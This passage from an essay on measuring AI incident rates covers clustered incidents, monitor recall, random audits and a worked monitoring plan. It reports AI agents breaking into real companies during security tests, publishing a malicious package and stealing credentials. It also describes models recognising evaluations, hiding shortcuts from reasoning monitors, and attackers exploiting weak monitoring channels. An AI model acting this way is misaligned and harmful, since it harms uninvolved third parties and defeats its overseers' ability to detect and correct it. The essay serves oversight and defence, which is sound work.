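The reason is easiest to see if all incidents come from a few faulty applications, each of which fails in 1% of its records. A faulty application with 1,000 records would produce about ten incidents, so the search would almost certainly find it. An empty search is then equivalent to sampling 10,000 applications and finding none faulty, which gives an upper limit of 3 faulty applications in 10,000. Since 1% of a faulty application's records contain incidents, the limit on the incident rate is 3 per million records. If applications instead differ smoothly in how often they fail, following a beta distribution, the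 same correlation gives a limit of about 1.3 per million. The design effect is therefore a rough and fairly cautious guide for an empty search.

When clusters differ in size, m has to be an average that gives large clusters more weight, which lowers the equivalent number of independent records further. If one customer supplies a million of the ten million records, m rises from 1,000 to about 100,000. At the same correlation, the whole log provides only as much information as about 10,000 independent records, because that customer's failures could dominate the total. The company should calculate a separate rate for such a customer.

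Repeated tests of a model may not be independent either. After one of its models attacked real systems, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might do harm. Anthropic notes that asking again at the same points would have added little, because "multiple draws from the same actions highly correlate". Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) point out in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* that outsiders who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot verify that separate runs are independent.

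### Seven break-ins with a shared cause

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 show how hard it is to choose what to count. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI announced that OpenAI's models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had identified the first three incidents by the day after the review began. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

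In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched that of the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, which took credentials and reached a database of customer or business records in live use.
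- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after its intended target became unreachable and its attempts to abort the task failed.

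| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Runs that entered real systems | 7 |
| Incidents, as Anthropic counts them | 4 |
| Claude models involved | 4 |
| Companies that built the tests | 1 |
| Kinds of misconfiguration | 1 |

The AI Incident Database's page on Irregular, the company that built the tests, likewise has a single entry for the Opus 4.7 attack, although the attack took place in four runs.

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six that had entered real systems, or one in 23,500. The 95% range of one in 64,000 to one in 11,000 is much too narrow because it assumes the six were independent. Even if Irregular had built half of all the tests, there would be less than a 1% chance of seven independent break-ins all coming from its tests. Anthropic believes none of the break-ins would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The same open connection in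 a more widely used test might have led to hundreds.

Counting causes is also hard because Anthropic changed its account of them. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the configuration error exposed a second failure, in the models. The models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a task.

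A break-in therefore needed both an open connection and a model that would use it. Anthropic estimated how likely a model was to use one by rebuilding the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are probably too high, since the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were right when they concluded that the environment was fake. Still, if the real chances are anywhere near that high, most of the uncertainty about future break-ins is about how often someone leaves a connection open, and the seven runs provide only about one observation of that.

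### The same fault at four companies

Irregular's tests also led OpenAI, Meta and Google models into real systems. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models exploited a real website after the name of a fictional target again matched a real domain. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Meta as another company whose model reached real systems. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, reportedly run by Irregular. CyberScoop reports that Irregular normally checks that its fictional companies aren't real, and that Irregular blamed the matching name on human oversight.

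The four companies' disclosures are much closer to one piece of evidence about a single tester's environment than to four independent pieces of evidence about how often AI models break into real systems. They also give some information about how different models behave in that environment. An industry-wide rate would also depend on whose definition it used, because Google does not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned.

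The UK AI Security Institute's incidents had a different cause, since the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. But they were not all independent. OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible, so one agent's mistake enabled another's. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days on a shared message board in the Hugging Face attack.

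A company should count both incidents and their causes. It needs to count incidents, and the people or organisations harmed, to know whom to notify and how much damage there was. The number of separate causes is more useful for forecasts and error ranges.

### A rate that doesn't stay still

The Milky Way changes too slowly to affect a microlensing survey. Over 20 years, a typical lens moves about a tenth of an arcsecond relative to the stars behind it, so the population of possible lenses in front of a field stays practically the same. Published optical depths fell mainly because star counts improved. Astronomers need new injection tests when they change the camera, the observing schedule or the software, but the efficiency they measure for one set-up stays useful as long as they keep that set-up.

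AI companies change their models and system prompts within weeks, and the users change too. Williams and colleagues give rates of hateful content for four successive ChatGPT models: 11.4 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5, 38.0 with GPT-5.1, 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4. The rate of replies that broke the rules on self-harm was much steadier, between 3.7 and 5.6 per 100,000 for all four.

The rates also changed while a single model was in use. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger. Williams and colleagues warn that system prompt updates and other adjustments during a deployment confound this comparison. Some of the variation within a deployment may reflect OpenAI's own changes rather than drift in what users asked.

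Random error may also contribute. If a failure has a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, a weekly sample of 40,000 would contain about four cases on average, and anything from one to eight would be unremarkable. A company that reacted to every weekly change in so small a count would mostly be responding to random variation.

Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a rate stays the same until the next model release. Williams and colleagues took the conversations for their deployment simulation from a long period, which gives broader coverage. They now think using only the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

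### Detection changes along with behaviour

A new model can change the monitor's recall as well as the rate of incidents. Anthropic ran its existing safeguards over the transcripts of three of the break-ins. One safeguard, from its coding tool Claude Code, checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal model's.

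By contrast, the monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Anthropic concludes that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the transcript, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. The three tests differed in other ways, so the model isn't the only possible explanation, but the monitor's recall on Opus 4.7 would have been a poor estimate of its recall on Mythos 5.

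A change in detection efficiency can hide a change in the incident rate. Suppose a company confirms 20 incidents in March with a detection efficiency of 80%, which implies 25 in total. In April, the company switches to a new model, the efficiency falls to 40%, and it again confirms 20. The true number has doubled to 50, but anyone still using the old efficiency would report no change.

Upper limits also go out of date. If a search of ten million records finds nothing, but the records are split equally among five model versions, only two million concern the current version. Even with perfect detection and independent records, the limit for that version is one in 670,000, compared with one in 3.3 million for the whole log. When the company releases its next model, it will have no records from that model on the first day.

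### Resampling clusters instead of records

The usual way to calculate an error range for clustered data is to bootstrap over clusters. The company draws whole applications at random from its log, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the log contains. It calculates the incident rate in this sample, repeats the process a few thousand times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the error range.

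Suppose a log covers 10,000 applications of equal size, and one of them accounts for all ten confirmed incidents. Resampling individual records gives a range of about 4 to 17 incidents. Resampling applications gives 0 to 30, because the faulty application is absent from 37% of the samples and appears two or more times in 26%. The wider range better reflects the uncertainty, though a bootstrap is unreliable when so few applications have incidents.

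The result depends on choosing the right clusters. If Anthropic had grouped its seven break-ins by model, it would have had four clusters with one incident each, and they would have looked independent. Grouping them by test builder puts all seven in one cluster. When a company isn't sure what its incidents share, it can try several groupings (account, application, prompt template, tool, supplier) and use the one that gives the widest range.

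If a search finds no failures, the bootstrap can't produce an upper limit, because every new sample drawn from the data would contain none either. The company can instead divide 3 by the number of clusters to get an upper limit on the share of faulty clusters, provided that the search would almost certainly detect a faulty cluster.

### Recalibrating after each change

A company should repeat its injection tests whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, the agent's tools or the monitor. A small test is enough to detect a large fall in recall. With 100 independent planted incidents, a monitor with 80% recall will usually catch between 72 and 88, so catching only 60 would strongly suggest that recall has fallen.

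The planted incidents have to be varied, because the design effect applies to them too. If someone writes five templates and makes 20 versions of each, and the correlation between versions is 0.5, the 100 incidents provide about as much information as ten independent ones. The monitor could catch every version of four templates and none of the fifth, and the resulting 80% detection rate would be a poor guide to how well it catches a sixth.

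Between injection tests, the company can check whether the model's ordinary behaviour has changed. Garcia-Lorite and Merino propose running a fixed task many times, recording the share of each kind of response, and comparing the shares with an earlier baseline. One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares. If a model used to refuse a request 90% of the time, comply 8% and ask a question 2%, and the shares are now 80%, 17% and 3%, the distance is (10 + 9 + 1) / 2, or 10 percentage points. A large change is a reason to repeat the injection tests. But they acknowledge that rare responses may never appear in such a sample, so the lack of a large change doesn't show that rare failures have stayed rare.

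One advantage of shared causes is that a single check can prevent many incidents. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to have the model try to escape from it under close supervision, and to confirm that the challenge can be solved, because agents often look for another route when it can't. A tester may run one environment thousands of times, and the same check covers all of those runs.

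### Bursts

In AI logs, a sudden cluster of incidents is often the first sign of a new fault or jailbreak, so a company should investigate it promptly.

The Poisson distribution gives a starting point for deciding what counts as a burst. If a company normally confirms two incidents of some kind each week, and they are independent, it will see eight or more in about one week in 900. But a company that tracks 20 kinds of incident at this rate makes 1,040 comparisons a year, so it should expect about one false burst a year. Raising the threshold to ten would reduce that to about one false burst every 20 years.

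Real counts will cross these thresholds more often, because ordinary incidents already cluster. The company can set the threshold from its own past weekly counts, or count each prompt template or account only once. It can also look for bursts in raw activity without waiting for a confirmed incident. The UK AI Security Institute discovered its models' unauthorised actions on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, because security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. The institute contained the activity within about an hour.

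If a burst of flags follows an update to the monitor's instructions, running the monitor with the previous instructions on the same records would show whether the records or the monitor had changed.

Failures with a shared cause don't always happen close together in time. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and the earliest of the other three in April, so a weekly count would probably not have shown a burst. A count by test builder would have shown that all the known break-ins came from one company's tests. Companies should therefore look for clusters by supplier, tool and prompt template over several months, as well as by week.

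## People and models that can choose when to misbehave

Every microlensing survey has gaps. Telescopes can't observe stars by day or through cloud, moonlight adds noise, and for about four months a year the bulge is too close to the Sun. Breakdowns and delays cause more gaps. In 2015, KMTNet's Australian telescope started work about 130 days after the one in Chile. Kim and colleagues report that a short circuit caused by condensation affected data from the South African telescope for most of that year.

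Astronomers can measure how much these gaps lower detection efficiency, because the timing of microlensing events doesn't depend on the observing schedule. A 250-day season can include at most 68% of the year's very short events. Planted events with random peak times fall into the gaps as often as real ones do, so the measured efficiency already accounts for the loss.

A person or model that can predict a gap in AI monitoring may use it to misbehave. Suppose a monitor runs from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day. If accidents happen evenly around the clock, it covers half of them, but it covers no misuse by someone who knows its hours and avoids them. Checking a random half of all records would cover half of both the accidents and that person's misuse.

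### Average and worst-case efficiency

To compute a rate, astronomers need the efficiency averaged over the mix of events that nature supplies:

average efficiency = Σ wᵢ εᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of events of type i, and εᵢ is the efficiency for that type. When someone chooses the type, past shares are no guide. The relevant figure is then the lowest εᵢ among the options open to that person:

worst-case efficiency = min εᵢ

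Suppose a company plants 1,000 incidents in two channels, in proportion to its past incidents there:

| Channel | Planted | Found | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive coding tool | 970 | 947 | 98% |
| Overnight batch jobs | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Both | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The company can truthfully report an efficiency of 95%, which is the right number for accidents if their mix stays the same. But for anyone who deliberately uses the batch jobs, the efficiency is 10%. If someone commits 20 harmful acts there, the search will find about two, and dividing by 95% gives an estimate of 2.1.

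The best repair also depends on whether the goal is to improve the average or the worst case. A perfect monitor for the coding tool would raise the average to 97.3% but leave the worst case at 10%. Raising the efficiency for batch jobs to 50% would raise the average only to 96.2%, but it would make the search five times as likely to find a deliberate act there.

Someone who doesn't know which channel is weak and picks one at random faces an efficiency of about 54%. But people may find the weak channel over time, because they learn from failed attempts and tell each other what worked. Misuse can therefore shift to that channel even if nobody understands why it is weak.

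Measuring the worst case takes more planted incidents than measuring the average. With three of 30 planted incidents found, the true efficiency for batch jobs could be anywhere from 2% to 27%. A company that tests many channels will also find some that look weak by chance. If 20 channels all had a true efficiency of 80%, and the company planted 30 incidents in each, the lowest result would typically be about 66%. The company should retest the few lowest-scoring channels with new incidents before deciding which to repair.

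### What random audits can deter

Random audits leave no predictable gap. If a company audits a share a of its records, and its auditors recognise a harmful act with probability d, the chance of catching at least one of k acts is

1 − (1 − ad)^k

With an audit rate of 1% and a recall of 80%, ad is 0.008:

| Number of acts | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 7.7% |
| 50 | 33% |
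| 100 | 55% |
| 373 | 95% |

Someone planning 50 small data thefts has a one-in-three chance of being discovered, which may be enough to deter them, but someone planning a single grave act has less than a 1% chance. The expected penalty for the single act outweighs the gain only if the penalty itself is more than 125 times what the act is worth to that person. An attacker who can open a new account for free would lose little if discovered.

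To catch a single act half the time, the company would have to audit 62.5% of all records. Auditing by potential harm is usually better. If only 0.5% of tool calls could do grave damage, auditing all of them takes half as many checks as auditing 1% of everything, and it catches 80% of such acts instead of 0.8%. The company should still audit a few of the other calls at random, since its list of dangerous calls may be incomplete.

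The formula assumes that the auditors' misses are independent. Suppose instead that they always recognise 80% of methods and never recognise the other 20%. The chance of catching someone who uses one method 50 times is then 32%, almost the same as before, but it cannot exceed 80% however many times they use it.

Whether a company samples accounts or records makes a bigger difference. If it reads 1% of accounts in full, instead of 1% of records, it has only about a 1% chance of catching a person who commits 50 acts from one account. Sampling records is far better if a reviewer can recognise each act by itself, but reading whole accounts is necessary when the harm is visible only across many requests.

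### Models that recognise tests

Developers also test a model before they release it. The results reliably predict its behavior in deployment only if it behaves the same way in both settings, and a model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 can distinguish evaluations from real traffic. GPT-5.2 produced the trajectories, and separate runs of the same model classified them. These runs correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the trajectories from each of six groups of traditional evaluations, and mislabelled 5.38% of real production conversations as tests. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. Many of the mislabelled conversations came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

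A model that misbehaves only when it judges a conversation to be real can do so often and almost never be caught, even if it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and the model recognises 99% of the tests. Over 98% of the conversations it labels as tests will be real, so it will often behave well when no one is testing it. But only about one in 95,000 of the conversations it labels as real will be a test. The model could therefore misbehave in about 95% of real conversations, and testers would almost never see it.

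That calculation describes what such a model could do, and GPT-5.2 made its classifications because the researchers asked for them. While doing the tasks, it wrote about being in an alignment test much less often. It did so in 26.8% of tests for scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own), 1.2% of tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and 0.018% of real conversations. It may also have noticed tests without mentioning it.

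Tests built from real conversations are harder to recognise. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, the same classifier labelled 5.12% of conversations as tests, nearly the same share as in real traffic.

Newer models raise the same problem. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

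A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the findings. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know they are being monitored. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also detect safety tests.

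### Does recognition change behaviour?

Noticing a test and behaving differently because of it are separate things, and the evidence on the second is mixed.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, with one environment, and calls it very tentative.

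In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real work. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

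The two results may be compatible. peralice's extra line announced a test and also hinted that the test was about behaviour. If the hint caused the result, the important factor is whether a model can guess a test's purpose. Either way, a company can't assume that tests always make a model look safer than it is, so it has to measure how testing changes each model's behaviour.

Anthropic's published figures don't settle this for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the model's audit transcripts scored high for awareness of being tested, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A high score is supposed to mean that the awareness affected something the model did, but cheema found little or nothing in Anthropic's report on whether it made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

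Models can also mistake reality for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an AISI evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The team therefore recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real.

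### Training that hides the signal

Astronomers can reuse a selection cut for decades without affecting the stars, but training a model to avoid a monitor's flags changes the behaviour the monitor is supposed to measure.

In October 2026, Google published an example from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the frequency of those words stayed roughly constant,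 which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less.

To see what this does to a count, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the total then rose by 26%, in line with the signs in its solutions:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

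A monitor that read only the reasoning, and caught every shortcut mentioned there, would show a 10% drop in shortcuts when they had actually become 26% more common, because its recall would have fallen from 89% to 64%.

thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, states the general rule, which is never to train on the evidence that you rely on to detect misbehaviour. He bases it on an OpenAI paper in which models under enough training pressure learned to hide their intent.

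Training can lower a monitor's recall even if the model doesn't learn to hide anything. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times in a sample, and the monitor flags 90 of them. Training on those flags eliminates nine-tenths of the flagged behaviour and none of the rest, leaving nine flagged cases and ten unflagged ones. The model has improved, with 19 failures instead of 100, but the monitor's recall has fallen to 47%. A company that still assumed 90% recall would estimate ten failures from the nine flags, instead of 19.

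There is a case for training on a monitor's findings if the company stops using that monitor to estimate failure rates. It can estimate those rates with a second monitor that it keeps out of training. The second monitor also becomes less reliable, though more slowly, if the company repeatedly chooses the model version that the monitor flags least.

### How much to publish

OGLE and KMTNet can publish all their thresholds because a lens can't use them to avoid detection. Kim and colleagues released their events' light curves and their search procedure, and they point out that a mostly automatic search, with little human judgement, allows objective rate estimates. Such openness also let Hawkins and García-Bellido challenge OGLE's limits on dark matter in detail.

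AI companies have a good reason to keep details of their monitoring secret. In the two-channel example, telling an attacker which channel is weak lowers the detection efficiency against that attacker from 54% to 10%. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in the monitoring. In April 2026, Anthropic had to correct its own account of which part of its monitoring it had tested, and few people outside the company could have spotted the error.

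Secrecy is also unreliable. Employees and contractors come and go, attackers learn from refusals, and an agent working on a company's own code may be able to read the monitor's settings. Cryptographers design ciphers to stay secure even when the enemy knows everything except the key. Random audits come close to that standard, because a company can publish the method and the audit rate and keep secret only which records it will draw. Publishing a fixed cut-off would give attackers much more useful information. The company can calculate its worst-case efficiency by assuming that the attacker has read all its documents. If the result is alarming, the company should fix the weakness whether or not anyone publishes it.

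Much of the information outsiders need is of little use to an attacker, including the definition of an incident, the false-alarm rate, the number and kinds of planted incidents, and the lowest efficiency measured, without naming the channel. The company can keep exact scores, the monitor's instructions and the location of a known weakness private until it has fixed or replaced them.

Williams and colleagues suggest that companies share forecasts of misbehaviour before a release and the observed rates afterwards, so outsiders can check the forecasts' accuracy without seeing a threshold. They also tried a check that needs no private logs, using 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 for each of three models. Forecasts from this public data were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The public-data forecasts were right about which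 of two models behaved better 64% of the time, so they give outsiders only a coarse check.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes putting independent evaluators inside the company to check details that have to stay private. The evaluators would test specific claims, including that the company's monitors cover every internal use of its agents, would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and can themselves be trusted. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming, has announced a pilot with OpenAI. METR's review of Anthropic gives some reason to expect this to work, since the examples that changed METR's view of the company's monitoring were never public. The review also suggests that companies should not be able to silence evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed it, and when a company has that power, the public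 can learn little from an evaluator's silence.

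## A monitoring plan worked through with numbers

The service in this example is invented, as are all numbers without a named source. It handles 20 million conversations a day. One in 2 million contains an incident, which makes ten a day, but the company doesn't know this and wants to find out through the search. It has five reviewers, who can each read 50 conversations a day at a little under ten minutes per conversation, for a total of 250.

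A small classifier scores every conversation, with 90% recall and a 0.5% false-alarm rate. A large language model then reads the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the real incidents and 0.2% of the false alarms. Suppose also that the reviewers recognise 90% of the incidents they read.

| Step | Real incidents per day | Harmless conversations per day |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10 | 20 million |
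| Flagged by stage one | 9 | 100,000 |
| Kept by stage two | 8.1 | 200 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 7.3 | |

About 8 of the 208 cases in the reviewers' queue are real, so its precision is about 4%. The whole search has a detection efficiency of 73%, and each of the three steps loses roughly one incident a day.

Stage one is ordinary by current standards. Anthropic's April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview reports that its monitors flagged 1% to 1.2% of the internal traffic they read. Stage two is much more demanding. Anthropic's second stage drops 95% of the first-stage flags, and Anthropic still needs a summarising tool to choose the few cases that researchers see. The same 95% cut would leave 5,000 cases a day here. The weapons classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe flag 0.05% of traffic, which would be 10,000 cases here.

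A small test can't show that a monitor is this selective. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial filter for harmful text, found no false flags in three categories, each with about 115 harmless English cases. That result can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, which would mean 640,000 flags a day on this service. Running the monitor on one day of real traffic would show whether it is selective enough.

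### What changes the queue

| Change | Cases per day | Real incidents among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 208 | 8.1 | 3.9% |
| Incidents ten times rarer | 201 | 0.8 | 0.4% |
| Both stages miss the same incidents | 209 | 9 | 4.3% |
| Stage two keeps 2% of false alarms | 2,008 | 8.1 | 0.4% |
| Grouping halves the queue | 104 | 8.1 | 7.8% |

If incidents were ten times rarer, the reviewers would have almost as much to read but would confirm about 0.7 incidents a day instead of seven. They can therefore infer almost nothing about the number of incidents from the length of the queue.

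Shared misses slightly improve the result in the third row because an incident must pass both stages. If each stage alone catches 90 of 100 incidents, 81 pass both when the misses are independent and 90 pass both when the stages miss the same ten. Shared misses become a problem when the company uses one stage to check the other, because stage two would find none of the incidents that stage one had missed.

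False alarms shared by both stages are worse. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer security, describes a similar two-stage design whose second stage raises precision from 14% to 57%. That gain depends on the stages making independent errors, and the review calls two prompts to one model "one detector with extra latency". In the invented service, if stage two wrongly kept 2% of stage one's false alarms instead of 0.2%, the reviewers could read only one case in eight, and about one real incident a day would reach them.

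Grouping near-copies saves reviewers 104 readings a day. The 7.8% precision assumes that each real incident is in its own group. If real incidents also pair up, about four groups will contain an incident and grouping won't change the precision, but reviewers will still save the time. The company could use that time to read the extra alarms from a looser stage-two threshold. If doubling the false alarms raised stage two's recall from 90% to 93%, about 100 more incidents a year would reach the reviewers.

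Computing power is less of a constraint. In one version of the weapons classifiers, 10% of traffic reached the second stage, and the first stage still accounted for about 77% of the computation. The company in this example could also loosen its first stage, but only if the second stage could reject the extra flags.

### Why random audits can't verify recall

Lawyers searching a company's documents for those relevant to a lawsuit have a similar problem. They often check the search with an elusion test, reading a random sample of the documents it rejected. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from the legal-search association ACEDS, notes that estimating recall by random sampling becomes more burdensome as relevant documents get rarer. Darrell (2018), in *Difficulty of Recall Estimation*, quotes a rule of thumb for the sample size of 400 documents divided by the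 prevalence. Such a sample should contain about 400 relevant documents, enough to estimate recall to within about five percentage points. At one incident in 2 million, the rule gives a sample of 800 million conversations, or 40 days of the service's entire traffic.

Suppose the company settles for less and hires four more teams of reviewers, who together read 1,000 conversations a day from those that never reached the queue. After a year they have read 365,000 and found no failures. By the rule of three, the rate of missed failures is below about one in 120,000.

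The plan actually misses 1.9 incidents a day among 20 million conversations, or about one in 10 million. A limit of one in 120,000 would allow 164 missed incidents a day. Since the queue contains about eight incidents a day, the year's work has shown only that at least 5% of incidents reach the reviewers, while the true share is 81%.

The usual point estimate of recall is no better. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes how to calculate it by sampling the flagged and unflagged sets separately and scaling up the number of relevant documents found in each. In 28 years out of 29, the audit would find no missed incidents, and the estimate would be 100%. In the other year, it would probably find one, which would scale up to 55 missed incidents a day and give an estimate of 13%.

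To show that at least half of all incidents reach the reviewers, the four teams would have to read 7.4 million conversations without finding an incident. That would take 20 years, and there is about an even chance that they would find one and the test would fail.

More efficient sampling helps, but not enough. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a method more than six times as efficient as random sampling when errors are very rare. A sixfold gain here would raise the lower limit on recall from 5% to about 23%.

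By contrast, if the company plants 20 varied incidents and 16 reach the queue, recall on similar incidents is at least 56%. The company could run this test in two days.

### Dividing the reviewers' day

The queue takes 208 of the 250 daily readings, which leaves 42 for checking the search itself.

| What the reviewers read | Cases per day | Real incidents among them per year |
|---|---|---|
| The queue | 208 | about 3,000 |
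| Planted incidents that reach the queue | 8 | none |
| Second readings of rejected cases | 9 | 13 |
| Conversations just below the stage-two threshold | 20 | 3 |
| Random conversations from outside the queue | 5 | 0.0002 |

Each planted case that reaches a reviewer takes ten minutes to review, so the company plants only ten a day. That makes 300 a month, enough to measure a detection efficiency of 73% to within five points. If the cases cover five kinds of incident, the efficiency for each kind is known only to within about 11 points. The cases also have to differ from one another.

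Someone should also try to evade the monitor, because average recall is a poor guide to the worst case. In Anthropic's April figures, one of its monitors had recall above 85% on most tests but about 0% against the best strategy a METR staff member devised in three weeks.

The plan includes second readings because reviewers make mistakes too. They reject about 200 cases a day, of which about one in 250 is a real incident. ACEDS warns in another article that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified. Anthropic found the same weakness in its checks on training environments, where people had dismissed some correct flags as false positives and flawed environments stayed in use longer.

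For the sample just below the threshold, the company draws 20 conversations at random each day from the 1,000 highest-scoring ones that stage two rejected. The table lists three incidents a year for this sample, on the assumption that half of stage two's misses score that high. Because the company samples one in 50 of these conversations, each incident found counts as 50. Reviewers also learn what kinds of incident stage two rejects. At Anthropic, the first stage flagged two cases in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrated on catastrophic risks. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that sampling by score stays unbiased even if the classifier is poor, because a person makes the final decision. A poor classifier only makes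 the estimate less precise.

The five random conversations a day are worth reading because they would probably expose any unlisted failure that affects more than about one conversation in 600, though they will almost certainly never include an incident.

### Urgent cases and the archive

A queue that people read once a day is too slow when someone could still stop the harm. For its high-risk tests, Anthropic has built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes how chats in which users plan to hurt others go to a small trained team that can ban accounts.

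Such a team can fall behind. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. The alert rule therefore has to limit the number of alerts. A conversation skips the queue if the harm is still preventable and its stage-one score is above a second, much higher threshold, which the company sets to produce about ten alerts a day. Someone on call, in addition to the five reviewers, looks at each alert within 30 minutes. This workload is tolerable if one alert in ten is a real emergency.

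*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with the same pair of thresholds, in which a second, more expensive model reads only the inputs that score between them. The main benefit for urgent cases is that nobody has to wait for the second model.

About 57 incidents a month never reach the reviewers. A later search of the archive can recover some of them because by then the company may have a better monitor, a complaint, or a known incident to use as a pattern. The plan allows reviewers to read 500 extra cases a month, which takes two more days of their time. If the search recovers a third of the missing incidents, 19 of the 500 cases will be real incidents, about the same precision as the daily queue. The known incidents should stay in the archive to test whether the search finds them, as the four known break-ins did in Anthropic's wider scan.

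The archive has to keep logs for longer than a failure might go undetected. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar points out that the earliest incident in Anthropic's first disclosure went undetected for about three months, and that nothing in the company's reply suggests its systems would ever have caught it. A company that deletes all its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of that incident before it knew to look for it.

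### When to measure again

The company plants about 70 incidents a week and should confirm about 51 of them. Chance alone would bring the count below 42 less than one week in 100, so if the count falls that low, the company stops to find the cause.

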